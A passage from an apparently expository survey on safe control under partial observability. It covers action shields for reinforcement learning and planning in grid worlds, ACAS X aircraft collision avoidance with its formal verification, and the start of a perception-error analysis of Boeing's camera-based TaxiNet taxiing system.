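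Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that CPLUS solves problems that are challenging for existing tools. This is true of each older tool separately, since PAYNT fails on the long hallway and Storm on the random grids. But in these two groups, every problem that CPLUS solved was also solved by PAYNT or Storm. Someone who already runs both would benefit more from smaller controllers than from additional solutions. For Refuel, the CPLUS controller has three nodes, while Storm's calculation covered 26 million beliefs. A rover can run a three-node controller with almost no computation, and an engineer can read it.

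The value of 0.72 for Refuel is only a lower bound. Junges and colleagues found, in two seconds, a policy that reaches the goal with probability one on an instance with the same grid size, battery, number of states and number of observations. Versions of Refuel differ between papers, so the two models may not be identical. If they are, exploring 26 million beliefs failed to find a perfect controller that a check for policies that succeed with probability one would have found almost immediately, and a designer would do well to run that check first.

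## A learning agent in the same grid worlds: blocking unsafe actions

The search for a safe policy stops at the first one that qualifies, and that policy may be slow or wasteful. A designer can use reinforcement learning to look for a better one. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring higher rewards. Early in training, though, the agent acts almost at random, and some of its actions lead into a trap.

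Synthesis can prevent this if it computes a set of permitted actions for each situation instead of a single policy. During operation, a shield blocks every action outside the current set, and the agent chooses freely among the rest.

### The winning region

For an almost-sure reach-avoid specification, a shield needs only the belief support, as a single policy does. Junges and colleagues call a belief support winning if some policy starting from it meets the specification. A winning region *W* is a set of winning belief supports.

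Suppose the current support is *B*, the robot takes action *a*, and reading *z* follows. The new support is

$$B'(a,z)=\{\,s' : \Pr(z\mid s')>0 \text{ and } \Pr(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\,\}$$

This is the belief update with the numbers left out. The shield permits an action if the new support is in *W* whatever the reading turns out to be:

$$\nu(B)=\{\,a : B'(a,z)\in W \text{ for every possible reading } z\,\}$$

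At each step, the shield updates the support and gives the agent the list ν(*B*) of permitted actions. An agent that keeps to the list never enters a bad state, because every permitted action leads back into *W*. It might still wander inside *W* forever without reaching the goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) states that a fair agent reaches the goal with probability one. An agent is fair if it never permanently stops choosing a permitted action in a situation that keeps recurring. An agent that chooses at random among the permitted actions is fair. The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

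The agent can mix permitted actions in any way only because the specification requires success with probability 1. Suppose the specification instead allowed a 1% chance of failure, and the map had two shortcuts that each carried a 0.8% chance of failure. The agent could safely take either shortcut within that limit, but taking both would raise its chance of failure to about 1.6%. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent has not taken the first, so a fixed list of permitted actions for each situation cannot include both. Junges and colleagues note that a largest winning region exists for almost-sure specifications but not for probability thresholds.

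### A corridor worked by hand

The following map has three ordinary cells, A, B and C, with pits around them and the goal below C.

| A | B | C | pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| pit | pit | goal | pit |

A rover starts in A. Its sensor shows only whether it is in a pit, at the goal or on ordinary floor, so A, B and C look the same. *Step* moves the rover one cell right, *dash* moves it one or two cells right, and *down* moves it one cell down. *Back* moves it one cell left, except in A, where a wall stops it.

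If the rover dashes from A, it ends up in B or C, and the reading is "ordinary floor" either way. The shield now has to block *down*, which leads to the goal from C but into a pit from B. It also has to block *step* and *dash*, because both end in a pit if the rover is in C. That leaves only *back*, which takes the rover to A or B. A second *back* takes it to A for certain, because of the wall. From there, two steps and *down* lead to the goal. The table gives the permitted actions for every belief support.

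| Where the rover may be | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | step, dash, back | down |
| B | step, back | dash, down |
| C | back, down | step, dash |
| A or B | step, back | dash, down |
| A or C | back | step, dash, down |
| B or C | back | step, dash, down |
| A, B or C | back | step, dash, down |

All seven supports are winning, since the rover can always return to the wall and start again. Without a reverse gear, a rover that may be in B or C has no safe action, so this support drops out of the winning region and the shield must block *dash* in A. The support "A or B" also drops out, because *step* leads from it to "B or C". The winning region shrinks to the three single cells and the goal. The shield permits only one action in each cell, so the agent has nothing left to learn.

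### Computing the region with a SAT solver

One can check seven supports by hand, but a whole grid world has too many. Junges and colleagues compute the region with the SAT-based method from the previous section, and each new piece of policy the solver finds adds supports to the region. In the corridor with the reverse gear, the solver could first find that *down* wins from C, then that *step*, *down* wins from B, and then that *step*, *step*, *down* wins from A. After that, *back* wins from "A or B", and one more *back* wins from "A, B or C". The computation ends when the solver finds nothing new.

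The program does not have to store every support separately, because every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning. For example, a policy that wins when the rover may be in any of three cells also wins when it can be in only two of them. For the corridor, the single set "A, B or C" represents all seven supports.

A designer who wants only one policy can stop computing the region once it includes the starting position. Continuing the computation improves a shield, which blocks fewer actions when the region is larger. On the 6 × 6 Refuel map, the region had about 8 million supports after two seconds, when it first included the start, and about 120 billion when the computation ended after six seconds. On the 8 × 8 Obstacle map, it grew from 4.5 billion supports in under a second to 380 trillion in 30 seconds.

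The method can miss supports from which only a more complicated policy wins. Junges and colleagues report that it found the largest possible region on their benchmarks, but they could check this only on the three instances that their model checker also solved. A missed support makes the shield stricter than necessary, but not unsafe.

### Learning behind a shield

Carr and colleagues tested such shields with five deep reinforcement learning methods on the six grid worlds from the previous section. Computing each shield took a few minutes at most. The table shows the results for one of these methods, REINFORCE, with 5,000 training episodes. The counts are averages over the six worlds. An episode can contain at most one violation.

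| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are expected, because the shield's model contained exactly the moves that were possible in the simulator. They confirm that the software works as proved, but not that a real robot would be safe. The effect on learning is more informative, since no theorem predicts it. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it reaches the goal after about 47 steps on average, so it collects rewards to learn from before it has learned anything. In Avoid, an agent without a shield learned to hide in a corner that the patrols never visit, and scored about −100, compared with a possible 991.

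Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the belief support as an additional input. This sped up learning with and without a shield. Unshielded agents still made unsafe choices, because an agent can know where it might be without knowing where an action leads.

In the last two rows of the table, the agent trained with the shield for a while and then without it. When Carr and colleagues applied the shield with a steadily falling probability, the agent learned to imitate it and rarely broke the rules afterwards. Five violations are far fewer than 1,023, but an agent without its shield no longer has a safety guarantee. They suggest removing the shield in cases where it is too strict and entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

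Shielding helped only a little in Evade, where a randomly moving agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield there mostly blocks moves that would very rarely cause a collision, and the agent can often choose another move that is just as good. Unshielded agents took these risks and usually avoided a collision, so their average reward was nearly as high as that of shielded agents.

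### Shielding a planner

A shield can also work with an agent that does not learn. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to POMCP, which is an online planner like DESPOT and represents its belief by sampled states called particles.

The experiments used four shields, which differ in two ways. The shield can check only the robot's next action (prior pruning), or it can also check every action inside the simulations (on-the-fly backtracking). The winning region is computed either once for the whole map or separately for its parts. The table shows the average return over ten runs, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal. A dash means computing the region took more than an hour.

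| Problem | States | No shield: visits to unsafe states | No shield: return | Whole map, next action | Whole map, all actions | Parts, next action | Parts, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.0 | 979 | 930 | 968 | 922 | 969 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
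| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run entered an unsafe state. In every comparison, checking every simulated action gave a higher return than checking only the next action. A planner that checks only the next action simulates futures that include moves the shield will later block, so it can head for a shortcut it will never be allowed to take. On the 9 × 9 Refuel map, the negative returns imply that the rover stayed safe but rarely, if ever, reached its destination.

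The particles weaken the guarantee because a sample can omit a state that is unlikely but possible. If a state has a probability of 0.0001, then 10,000 independent samples miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The shield then uses a support that is too small and may permit an action that is fatal in the missing state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this for prior pruning and recommend a sufficiently large number of particles. They describe the other variant as safe without this caveat, although it relies on particles too. Tracking the exact support alongside the particles would solve the problem and requires only the list of possible moves.

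### The right moves, with or without the right probabilities

Like the almost-sure policies of the previous section, a shield remains valid even if every probability in the model is wrong, as long as the model has exactly the same possible moves and readings as the real system.

A shield can permit a fatal action if its model leaves out a possible move. Suppose the corridor rover has no reverse gear, and the modeller overlooked that *step* occasionally fails to move it. After two steps, the shield calculates that the rover is in C and permits only *down*. If one of the steps failed, the rover is still in B, and *down* sends it into a pit. No reading could have revealed the mistake, because the cells look alike.

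A cautious modeller can include every move that might be possible. Carr and colleagues state that this is enough when the specification only requires avoiding bad states. (A sentence introducing their theorem reverses the condition, but the formal definition is correct.) The calculated support then includes every state the robot could really be in, and perhaps some others, so extra moves can only make the shield stricter. Including every possible move is not enough when the robot must reach the goal, because the shield may let it into a room whose only exit is a passage that exists in the model but not in reality.

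A shield's caution can also make the goal unreachable. If the rover has its reverse gear back and *step* can fail, the rover can never be certain that it is in C, so the shield never permits *down*. A shield that only enforces avoiding pits lets the rover move around the corridor safely forever, but no policy is certain to reach the goal without risking a pit.

The same thing happens with any sensor that can give any reading in any state, such as the one at the lane in the first section. Cameras interpreted by neural networks often behave this way. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, agree that support-based shields are sound, but find they can be too conservative to be usable. Their own shield uses estimated error rates, but gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

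### Splitting the map

The computation also becomes too slow as maps grow. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reports that computing a shield for Obstacle took 18 seconds with 65 states, about ten minutes with 101 and an hour and three quarters with 257. With 401 states, it exceeded the time limit of 100,000 seconds.

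Dividing the map into parts greatly reduces the number of supports. Sixty cells that look alike have 2⁶⁰ possible supports, about 10¹⁸. Splitting them into four groups of 15 reduces this to 4 × 2¹⁵, or about 130,000, ignoring the cells along the borders.

Sheng and colleagues first compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal. They then move outwards room by room, using the doorways into that region as goals for the neighbouring rooms. This method can miss some winning supports. In one of their examples, the robot can succeed from a certain cell only by backing into the next room and then returning past an obstacle. The computation for each room ends the task when the robot leaves, so it does not find this route.

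Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu compute a separate shield for each part of the map. During operation, they divide the belief support among the parts, and the robot may take only actions that all the shields permit. They prove that the robot then never enters a bad state, but not that it reaches the goal. The corridor without a reverse gear shows how it can fail to. If A and B are in one part and C is in the other, the first shield permits *dash* from A, because it treats arriving in C as success. Afterwards the rover may be in B or C. The first shield now permits only *step* and the second only *down*. Since no action is permitted by both, the rover is stuck, although it has not fallen into a pit.

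In the experiments, splitting reduced the time for the 101-state Obstacle map from 598 to 55 seconds and made the 401-state map solvable in about 27 minutes. The paper claims shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its reported model sizes show a smaller gain. The largest model with a feasible single shield has 10,368 states, while the largest model of known size on which the split version worked has 49,235, about five times as many. The paper doesn't give the total number of states for one still larger map.

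Agents with split shields had no violations. During learning they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents without one. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, mostly cutting the grid into quadrants. For worlds with a second moving agent, they used 16 parts, one for each combination of the two agents' quadrants.

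## Aircraft collision avoidance: an optimised policy that was verified afterwards

Airliners carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its designers have to weigh the probability of a collision against the nuisance of a needless alert, using noisy measurements of where the other aircraft is. They could not build it like the shields in the grid worlds, which block every action that could possibly end badly, because the other pilot might do almost anything and hardly any advice is certain to work. Crews would also lose trust in a device that interrupted them at every remote possibility of a collision.

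### The rules of TCAS

Regulations today require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the American mandate to two collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, which together killed 226 people. TCAS locates an approaching aircraft, the intruder, by querying its transponder, a radio that replies automatically. If the intruder becomes a threat, TCAS issues an advisory such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

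*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS selects an advisory. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. If both the time and the distance are too small, it calculates what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended with constant acceleration. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough. Many further rules allow for sensor errors and determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.

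Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond. But it relies on pilots behaving as its designers assumed. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other. The first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the second descended as TCAS advised. TCAS did not reverse the second crew's advisory, and the aircraft collided.

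Engineers later added a rule for that situation. Every such change can affect collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. TCAS also alerts too often. Kochenderfer and his co-authors report that in some situations more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

### A table in place of rules

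The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a successor, ACAS X, around 2010. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of the expected cost of every advisory in every state. Designers write a model and a list of costs, and a computer calculates the table from them. The system then picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. This is synthesis, but it minimises expected cost and does not have to keep the probability of failure below a fixed limit.

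The model is an MDP. For the version that gives vertical advice, a state consists of five variables:

- the altitude difference between the two aircraft
- the own aircraft's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the previous advisory
- the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally

The previous advisory matters because reversing it carries an extra penalty. The single number τ can represent the whole horizontal situation because climbing or descending does not change it. In the model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. The model assigns a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

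### Working backwards from the collision

The computer fills the table by dynamic programming, starting at τ = 0 and working backwards. In a toy version with made-up numbers, altitude comes in levels. Being at the intruder's level at τ = 0 carries a penalty of 100, and each step with an alert carries a penalty of 1. "Climb" raises the aircraft by one level with probability 0.6, by two with probability 0.2 and not at all with probability 0.2. "Descend" does the same downwards. Without an alert, the aircraft keeps its level with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down by one level with probability 0.2 each.

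One step before the aircraft meet, the expected costs are:

| Own aircraft is | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| one level above the intruder | 20 | 1 | 61 |
| at the same level | 60 | 21 | 21 |
| one level below the intruder | 20 | 61 | 1 |

At the intruder's level, for example, a climb fails to move the aircraft with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21. The lowest expected cost in each row becomes the cost of that state. Two levels above the intruder, the cost is 0 because the aircraft needs no alert.

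The next step back uses these costs instead of the collision itself. At the same level with two steps to go, a climb costs

$$1 + 0.2\times 21 + 0.6\times 1 + 0.2\times 0 = 5.8,$$

and no alert costs 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 1 = 13. Climbing is still better, but by less, because a pilot who gets no alert now can still get one at the next step. With four steps to go, staying silent costs 2.30 and climbing 2.47, so the best advice is to wait, even though the aircraft are on a collision course.

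ACAS X's optimised table also delays some alerts when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. A short delay can show which aircraft will end up higher and so avoid an advisory that the system would later have to reverse. Their model needed up to 10 million states. Computing the table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012, and the result was about 300 megabytes.

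### Looking up a state that nobody can see

During a flight, ACAS X does not know which row of the table it is in. Transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and estimates of the intruder's direction are poor. Once per second, the tracking software combines the latest measurements into a belief, which it represents by a finite set of weighted sample states. ACAS X then averages the table's costs over these samples and picks the advisory with the lowest average:

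$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here *b*(*s*) is the weight of state *s* and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the table's cost for advisory *a* in that state. This method, called QMDP, accounts for uncertainty about the future during the optimisation and uncertainty about the current state during the look-up.

Averaging costs can give different advice from averaging positions. Suppose that one step before the meeting, the own aircraft is equally likely to be one level above or one level below the intruder. "Climb" then has an expected cost of (1 + 61)/2 = 31, "descend" has the same, and "no alert" costs 20, so QMDP issues no alert. A system that kept only the average position would place both aircraft at the same level and order a climb or a descent. It would calculate the cost of either as 21, when the expected cost is 31. TCAS uses single estimates of this kind, and Katz and colleagues attribute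 part of the improvement in ACAS X to its use of the whole distribution.

### What the average leaves out

QMDP uses the costs in the table, which are calculated as if the system would see the true state from the next step on.

With the same belief but two steps to go, the averaged costs are 4.8 for no alert and 7.6 for a climb, so QMDP waits. The figure of 4.8 is low because QMDP calculates it as if the next measurement will show which aircraft is higher. If that measurement reveals nothing, waiting costs 24, whereas climbing in both steps costs 14. In that case, QMDP has chosen the worse option and underestimated its cost by a factor of five.

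For the same reason, QMDP cannot account for the value of the information an action brings. Suppose the robot at the lane could either look or pause with its sensor switched off. QMDP assumes the robot will know the true state after either action, so it gives both the same value. If looking uses any energy, the robot keeps pausing forever, because pausing gives it no new information.

This flaw probably matters less for aircraft. Transponders reply regardless of whether the aircraft is climbing or flying level, so an advisory has little effect on what the system learns, and no advisory exists mainly to gather information. The assumption that uncertainty will soon disappear is more doubtful. Katz and colleagues note that errors in the estimated direction of an intruder are correlated over time, so the next reading may contain the same error as the last, as in the fog at the lane.

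The alternative was to solve the POMDP itself. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, had proposed an MDP for sensors that locate the intruder precisely and a POMDP for other sensors. Bai, Hsu and colleagues wrote in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs* that existing algorithms for discrete-state POMDPs could not handle the state space of collision avoidance, and they used a newer algorithm that works with continuous states. Exact methods struggle with some grid worlds of a few hundred states, and the ACAS X model had millions. QMDP needs only the MDP's solution and, in flight, a weighted average that takes almost no computing time.

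### Why an optimum still needs checking

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected cost, but badly chosen costs can make a dangerous policy optimal. If an alert in the toy model cost 25 instead of 1, the best action one level above the intruder would be to give no alert, which would leave a 20% chance of collision.

The model can also be wrong. Early versions of the logic assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that the system can be less safe when real pilots respond differently, and they extend the method to account for uncertain responses.

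The deployed policy also differs from the optimised one. At look-up, ACAS X adds costs for requirements that do not fit easily into the MDP, such as not ordering a descent close to the ground. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other then adds a large cost to every advisory that conflicts with the message. With several intruders, ACAS X finds each advisory's worst value across all of them and picks the advisory whose worst value is best. The use of QMDP is another difference, and no optimality proof for the MDP covers any of these changes.

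### Simulated encounters and test flights

Most of the evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation. To generate realistic encounters, researchers fitted statistical models to nine months of radar tracks from across the continental United States. They also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, and added special procedures and deliberately difficult cases.

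Near mid-air collisions are so rare that ordinary simulation would need billions of runs to estimate a probability of one in a billion. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving them less weight. If a type of encounter is simulated 1,000 times as often as it occurs in reality, each collision in it counts as one thousandth of a collision. Another method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system can fail.

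In the 2012 results of Kochenderfer and colleagues, a near mid-air collision was 0.0896 times as likely with TCAS as without any system, and 0.0480 times as likely with ACAS X. The risk with ACAS X was therefore about 46% lower than with TCAS. (Their article gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The 54% is close to the share of the TCAS risk that remains with ACAS X.) The number of alerts in three common procedures changed as follows.

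| Normal procedure | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse at parallel runways because its designers had not included parallel approaches in the model. Nothing in the model distinguished two aircraft landing side by side from two on a collision course. Checking the policy against the same MDP could not have revealed this problem, but testing it on encounters from outside the model did.

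The developers used such results to adjust the costs and recompute the table. According to Katz and colleagues, this cycle of testing and tuning took 15 months. Checking was part of synthesis, as in the search for grid-world controllers, but here it produced statistical estimates and expert opinions instead of a proof.

The team then flew 279 scripted encounters in two flight-test campaigns, far too few to measure the risk of a collision but enough to correct the simulators and uncover several performance problems. In a further nine-month evaluation, they flew the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in ordinary operations across the United States, which led to changes in the tracking software and in the logic that warns pilots of nearby traffic.

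### Regions proved safe

Simulation covers only the encounters that someone generates. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, looked for guarantees that hold for every encounter of a certain kind. For each advisory, they worked out the region of positions and speeds in which following it prevents a near mid-air collision. They then compared the huge table with these regions instead of trying to prove anything about it directly.

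An example with round numbers shows how such a region arises. Two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the minimum the model assumes. The aircraft reaches the advised climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The intruder must still be at least 500 feet away horizontally at that point. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe if the intruder starts more than about 4,950 feet away. Climbing faster only adds height, so the result covers every way of obeying the advisory.

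The researchers proved the general version with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion. They described each region with two formulas. The implicit formula requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment. It is easier to prove correct but slow to evaluate, because it refers to infinitely many moments. The explicit formula splits the region into cases that a computer can check quickly. The researchers also proved that the two formulas are equivalent. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, note that this took significant manual effort, and automate the step from the implicit to the explicit formula. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas as a test case for proving that one version of a model can safely replace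 another.

Jeannin and colleagues checked version 13 of the ACAS X tables at 648 billion combinations of values, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. There were so many combinations because they varied horizontal distance, speed and angle separately, whereas the MDP has only τ. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have met it.

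When the researchers required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, they found about 15 billion counterexamples. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. The researchers therefore defined a weaker condition, which an advisory meets if a later one can still prevent the collision. This left between 32 and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about how quickly the pilot reacts and how strongly they accelerate. The higher number is about 0.14% of the combinations, but this is not a probability of failure, since the combinations are not equally likely in real flights.

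In one counterexample to the stricter condition, the own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and will pass in 20 seconds. If both aircraft keep their vertical rates, the own aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity gains only 68 feet while the intruder descends by 500, so they pass 32 feet apart. Unless a later advisory corrects it, the advice causes the near collision. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already working on a revision.

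A later advisory cannot always help. In another case, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and coming down faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and can follow a new advisory only after seven, no second advisory prevents a near collision, although an immediate instruction to climb would have prevented it. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into test encounters for the developers.

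Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. It assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The safety conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so some counterexamples may pose no danger. The researchers checked only the table's stored points, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. They call the result a thorough test rather than a verification.

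Most importantly for a system with partial observation, they assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft, as the optimisation did. In the toy model, the entry for "one level above, one step to go" is "climb", which is correct and would pass the check. But if the belief is split evenly between above and below, QMDP averages two correct entries and issues no alert. Checking the entries one by one cannot show whether that is safe.

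### An intruder free to manoeuvre

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game in which each pilot chooses manoeuvres independently, so the proof has to cover the worst choices that a confused intruder pilot might make. They derived conditions under which the own aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near mid-air collision.

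The guarantee requires limits on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can escape a strictly more agile aircraft. The theorem proves that a winning strategy exists, which is different from checking the table. ACAS X follows that strategy only if its advice stays within the proved regions.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

The table's size is a burden for onboard equipment, especially on small aircraft, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it. A network needs far less memory, but its advice can differ from the table's in some states, so evidence about the table does not automatically apply to the network. Katz and colleagues write that these networks became one of the first applications of neural network verification, which develops methods to prove properties of networks.

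A typical property is that the network always recommends an upward advisory when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. A proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, which sampling cannot do. But the proof concerns a single output of the network, and a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond.

In the counterexample, the advice "do not climb" meets the reasonable requirement that the system never tell a pilot to climb towards an intruder overhead, but it still leads to a near collision if the pilot keeps following it. Conversely, many advisories that would be unsafe if followed forever cause no harm, because the system corrects them in time. To show that the aircraft stay apart, an analysis has to cover the closed loop, in which the network's advice affects how the aircraft move and their new positions become the network's next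 inputs. With partial observation, the loop also includes the tracking software and its errors.

### From a table to approved equipment

Regulators approve ACAS X through a standards process rather than on the basis of a single proof. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, bring together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and controllers. The design team regularly reports safety and alert figures to their committees, and independent groups often evaluate the system. Once the members agree, the organisations publish a standard that specifies the required performance, the tests and the logic. The logic is in pseudocode for TCAS and in the programming language Julia for ACAS X.

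Aviation authorities then issue orders that tell manufacturers how to implement the standard. A manufacturer must also show that its equipment works safely on each type of aircraft. The table makes part of this easier, because every manufacturer can use the same one and an update replaces data without changing the program. Approval still depends on the simulations, since nobody can judge whether a table is safe by reading its millions of entries.

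Checking continues after the systems enter service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it also broadcasts a record of the advisory, which organisations on the ground collect and analyse. The designers of ACAS X had used such data from TCAS to identify which normal procedures caused needless alerts.

As of late 2025, TCAS was still the mandated system. ACAS Xa, its intended replacement on airliners, had a published standard. An FAA order covered ACAS Xa and a companion version, ACAS Xo. TCAS and ACAS X use the same coordination messages because TCAS will remain in service long after ACAS X is introduced. Other versions of ACAS X are for aircraft that cannot climb as fast as airliners, and they combine gentler vertical advice with turns. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an overview from a computing centre, lists ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters and urban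 air mobility. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended and that the accident shows the need for Xr.

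## An aircraft that taxis by camera: verifying a policy that already exists

The check of the ACAS X tables assumed that the system knew exactly where both aircraft were. Making the same assumption about an aircraft that steers by camera would leave almost everything that can go wrong out of the check.

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance from the centre line in metres) and heading error (its angle to the line in degrees). A controller then steers left, right or straight on, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line to remain on the taxiway. It must also keep its heading error within 35 degrees, because a larger angle would be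 hard to correct.

TaxiNet already exists, so this is a problem of policy verification: how likely is the aircraft to break one of these requirements?

### Why nobody can check the camera and the network directly

The networks that approximate the ACAS X table take only a few numbers as input, so an engineer can write down the range of inputs that a proof should cover. TaxiNet takes a colour picture of 360 × 200 pixels, which is 216,000 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show an aircraft three metres to the left of the line.

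A proof about the closed loop would also need a model of how the pictures arise, because the same position looks different in sunshine, in rain and through a dirty lens. Some researchers model the camera mathematically or train a second network to generate pictures, but the result then depends on how closely the generated pictures match real ones. Others work out a contract, a condition on the perception errors. If the errors meet this condition, the controller keeps the aircraft safe. This approach does not give the probability of an accident when the perception network sometimes breaks the contract.

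In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by replacing both the camera and the network with a single model of perception error. This only required running the network on pictures for which they knew the aircraft's true position.

### From 11,108 pictures to a table of errors

To get a finite model, they divided the 16 metres of permitted width into five 3.2-metre strips, and the permitted headings into left, roughly straight and right. This gives 15 combinations of position and heading. They sorted TaxiNet's estimates into the same strips and ranges, and counted how often each true value led to each estimate. Developers routinely compile such counts in a table called a confusion matrix. Boeing's 11,108 pictures gave the following matrix for heading.

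| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

If *C*(*i*, *j*) is the number of pictures with true value *i* and estimate *j*, the perception error model is

$$\Pr(\text{estimate } j \mid \text{true value } i)=\frac{C(i,j)}{\sum_k C(i,k)}$$

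When the aircraft points straight, TaxiNet correctly estimates "straight" with probability 4748/7035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 2139/7035 = 0.304, and "right" with probability 148/7035 = 0.021. The model stays this small however many neurons the network has.

Păsăreanu and colleagues made a second matrix for the position and treated errors in position and heading as independent. They note that a single matrix covering both would be more precise.

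They combined Boeing's real network with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement, both of which they wrote themselves. In one step of the model, an aircraft that turns left from the centre strip moves one strip left and ends up pointing left. If it then goes straight, it moves another strip left. If it turns right instead, it stays in its strip and points straight again. Turning left while already pointing left breaks the heading limit.

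The controller acts only on the latest estimate, so it is a finite-state controller with a single node. The 15 combinations and the failure states therefore form a Markov chain.

### Three moves to the edge of the taxiway

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. With perfect estimates it would go straight forever, so all the risk in this model comes from perception.

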